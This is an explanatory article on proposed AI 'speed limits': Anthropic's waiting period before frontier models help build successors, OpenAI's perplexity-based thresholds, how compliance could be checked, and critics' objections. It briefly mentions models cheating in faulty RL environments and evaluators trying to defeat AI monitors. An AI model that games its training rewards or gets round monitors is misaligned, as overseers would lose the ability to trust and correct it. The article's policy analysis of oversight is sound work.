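Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait. He wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend that period, according to Freedom Bunker.

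The rule targets full recursive self-improvement. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction under control.

How much a waiting period slows a lab depends on how well the previous model can do the newest model's work. Suppose a lab needs 120 days to build each new model when it can use its newest one from the first day. If it must wait 14 days to use the newest model, and work goes half as fast with the previous one, the lab completes seven days' worth of work during the wait and takes 127 days instead of 120.

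| Pace of work with the predecessor | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress without the new model | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Half as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 90% as fast | 1.4 days | 6 days | 9 days |

Anthropic is probably nearer the bottom row today. Even if its newest model made staff twice as productive as an earlier one did, as the informal polls suggested, a project in which AI can speed up only half the work would go only about 8% faster with the new model. A 14-day wait would then delay the next model by one day, and a 90-day wait by about six.

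The effect would be much larger in the situation Amodei fears. If a model could build its successor in 10 days, ten times as fast as its predecessor could, a 14-day wait would stretch that cycle to about 23 days, still allowing 16 generations a year. A 60-day wait would stretch it to 64 days, or fewer than six generations a year. The longer wait would therefore slow a runaway loop substantially, while the 14-day wait would slow it only weakly.

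A wait also gives people time to study the new model, regardless of how good the old one is. A 14-day wait includes 10 working days, half the minimum Charnock and colleagues recommend for even a basic remote test. A 60-day wait would be enough for that test and a second round of experiments. But a waiting period ends on a fixed date, whatever the tests find, unless someone has the power to extend it.

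### Checking a waiting period

Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay doesn't say whether anyone checks compliance with the 14-day rule, logs which jobs used the new model or publishes the log. It also quotes Amodei's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei was arguing for legislation, but the warning applies equally to his company's rule.

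An embedded evaluator could check most of a lab's compliance with a waiting period. They would need the date training ended, a list of the models that count as advancing the frontier, and a log of who used the new model and for which project. They would then read a sample of the sessions staff had labelled as safety work. This would expose fewer secrets than METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration did, because nobody should be using the new model for capability research during the wait. The evaluator could look for forbidden jobs without learning what the permitted research on older models had found.

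The label "safety work" is harder to check. For example, repairing a faulty RL environment can remove a chance to cheat, which is alignment work, but it also helps the next model learn to do the task properly, which makes it more capable. An engineer could honestly label that job as either safety or capabilities work. A lab could also have its new model write training examples for alignment during the wait, then later use those examples to improve general performance. To rule that out, an evaluator would have to trace the examples into the next model's training data, which is much more sensitive than a log of jobs.

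A law imposing a waiting period would also need to define carefully when the period starts. If it starts only when training officially ends, a lab could use a late checkpoint for capability research before declaring the model finished. The lab could also improve a model in many small steps and argue that none of them advanced the frontier.

### What perplexity measures

Pachocki published his proposal on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It relies on a number that labs already use to track pretraining. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicts the tokens that actually follow. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the correct ones:

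log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, which average −1.39. The log-perplexity is therefore 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

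This number tracks capability because predicting well requires knowledge. A model predicts the next line of a program better if it has worked out what the program does, and the next line of a proof better if it can follow the mathematics. Many tokens, such as closing brackets, are easy to predict. Once a model has learned those, most further improvement has to come from the hard ones, so a small change in the average can reflect a large change in ability.

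### The figures OpenAI published

*OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI measured its base models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the results would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
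|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| An unnamed recent model | About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | About 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it about 47%. The range that worries Pachocki begins at about 50%.

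OpenAI's chart also shows a steep acceleration in 2026. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that labs would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He also wants labs to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range and test their safety cases before anyone uses them. He didn't propose that range as the limit, and he set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety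 Limits*. He also didn't say who would verify the milestone, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

### Why the number is hard to share

Labs split text into tokens differently, and this alone can change the score. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, with a total loss of 80. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, they score 0.80 and 1.00 per token, although they predict the passage equally well.

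Microsoft avoided this problem because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in a post that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). For other labs, Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's size in bytes instead of its number of tokens. The two models in the example would then tie.

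If a threshold is based on how well a model predicts text, the result depends partly on the training data. A model trained mainly on code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mainly on books. A limit would also give labs a reason to make their models look less capable. A lab could leave some code out of pretraining, stay within the threshold and teach the model to program later. An outsider should therefore choose the test texts, cover many subjects and keep the texts secret from the labs.

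RL training is the most serious difficulty for a limit based on perplexity. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without reducing perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly all the capabilities OpenAI's models gained in that time, including most of the progress in reasoning. Such a rule therefore can't rely on perplexity alone.

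Nobody knows the lowest score a perfect model could reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable. On OpenAI's data, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable loss if that minimum were 0.6, but only 13% if it were 0.3. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki says much the same. Labs can use a perplexity threshold to decide when to pause and examine a model, but not to predict what they will find.

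### Checking a threshold

To confirm a lab's score, an evaluator would need the base model before RL, its tokeniser, and the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens. The evaluator could run the test on the lab's own computers and publish only whether the model had crossed the limit. This would reveal less to rivals than OpenAI has already disclosed voluntarily, and almost nothing about how the lab trained the model. The evaluator would also need a list of the lab's training runs, which is more sensitive, to check that the lab hadn't kept back a better model. To find a hidden run, the evaluator would have to check what the chips were doing, including those in the restricted clusters that Anthropic is building to keep most people out.

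A limit on the model itself is simpler than a waiting period because nobody has to sort research into safety and capabilities. But that difficulty returns with the milestone, since a lab could claim that it needs to train a model beyond the limit to test its monitors. The lab could also declare a monitor good enough after a lenient test. A rigorous test would require an evaluator to try to defeat the monitor, as METR did at Anthropic in March, and the evaluator would learn how to get round it.

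Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and hoped that other companies would follow. thezvi called on Anthropic to do so, but thinks securities law may make it difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share listing ends. Anthropic has said it prefers to measure capabilities directly, according to thezvi, but hasn't named a specific alternative. Amodei's own proposal for thresholds therefore has no number.

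### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements:

1. Risk assessments: Labs would assess frontier models before training them or using them internally, as well as before release.
2. Testing and auditing: A government agency or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block unsafe ones.
3. Embedded evaluators: Independent experts would have employee-like access to each lab.
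4. A speed limit on self-improvement: New frontier models would wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build more capable ones.
5. Pacing: Labs could not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability unless their safeguards had improved to match.

The fifth principle resembles Pachocki's proposal, except that a government agency would set the thresholds. This matters because labs that agree on a limit among themselves could violate antitrust law. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) address this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

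Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the new rules. thezvi strongly agrees on both points but worries that a reluctant lab could satisfy the first principle with a report that says little.

### Too much power, or too little effect

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei worries about aligning AI but overlooks the officials who could switch it off. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion column on his September essay, warns that international coordination could also import foreign restrictions on speech. A narrow law could reduce these dangers by limiting the agency to named risks and letting a lab appeal quickly to a court. Neither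 safeguard would help much if the agency were slow or under political pressure, and Amodei's outline gives it broad discretion.

Critics also think the rules would protect incumbents. Tech Trenches points out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford testing, evaluators and a long wait, while a challenger would have the same overhead and far less money. Amodei's law would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a challenger would face all its requirements just as it caught up. This criticism applies least to the waiting period, which slows the leader more than anyone behind if it covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's rule does.

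The law would not bind Chinese labs. In the middle row of the earlier table, a 60-day wait delays each American model by 30 days. If Chinese labs kept their present speed, a six-month lead would last about six generations, or two and a half years. If the previous model were 90% as fast as the new one, the lead would last five times as many generations. A better previous model therefore weakens the objection about China, but it also means the wait slows development less. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. thezvi, who thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, agrees that the country can take reasonable precautions.

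Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waits are too short and that progress could still accelerate dramatically under them, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The arithmetic supports his view for ordinary assisted research, though less so for a fully automated loop. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, raise a more fundamental objection. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so case-by-case approval might let companies continue dangerously with official backing. This objection applies most to the fifth principle because, unlike the waiting period, it requires an agency to judge whether safeguards match capabilities.

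Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Enforcing it would still require measuring how capable models are and finding hidden training runs.

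Anthropic's lobbying gives critics another reason for doubt. In October it circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal court. Tech Trenches reports that the danger had to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He wrote that the ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

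Amodei has since promised to make passing as much of the five principles as possible a top priority. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote on X that he agreed with much of the essay but expected Anthropic to keep opposing strong legislation. He proposed a test, quoted by Common Dreams, in which someone writes the bill Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.
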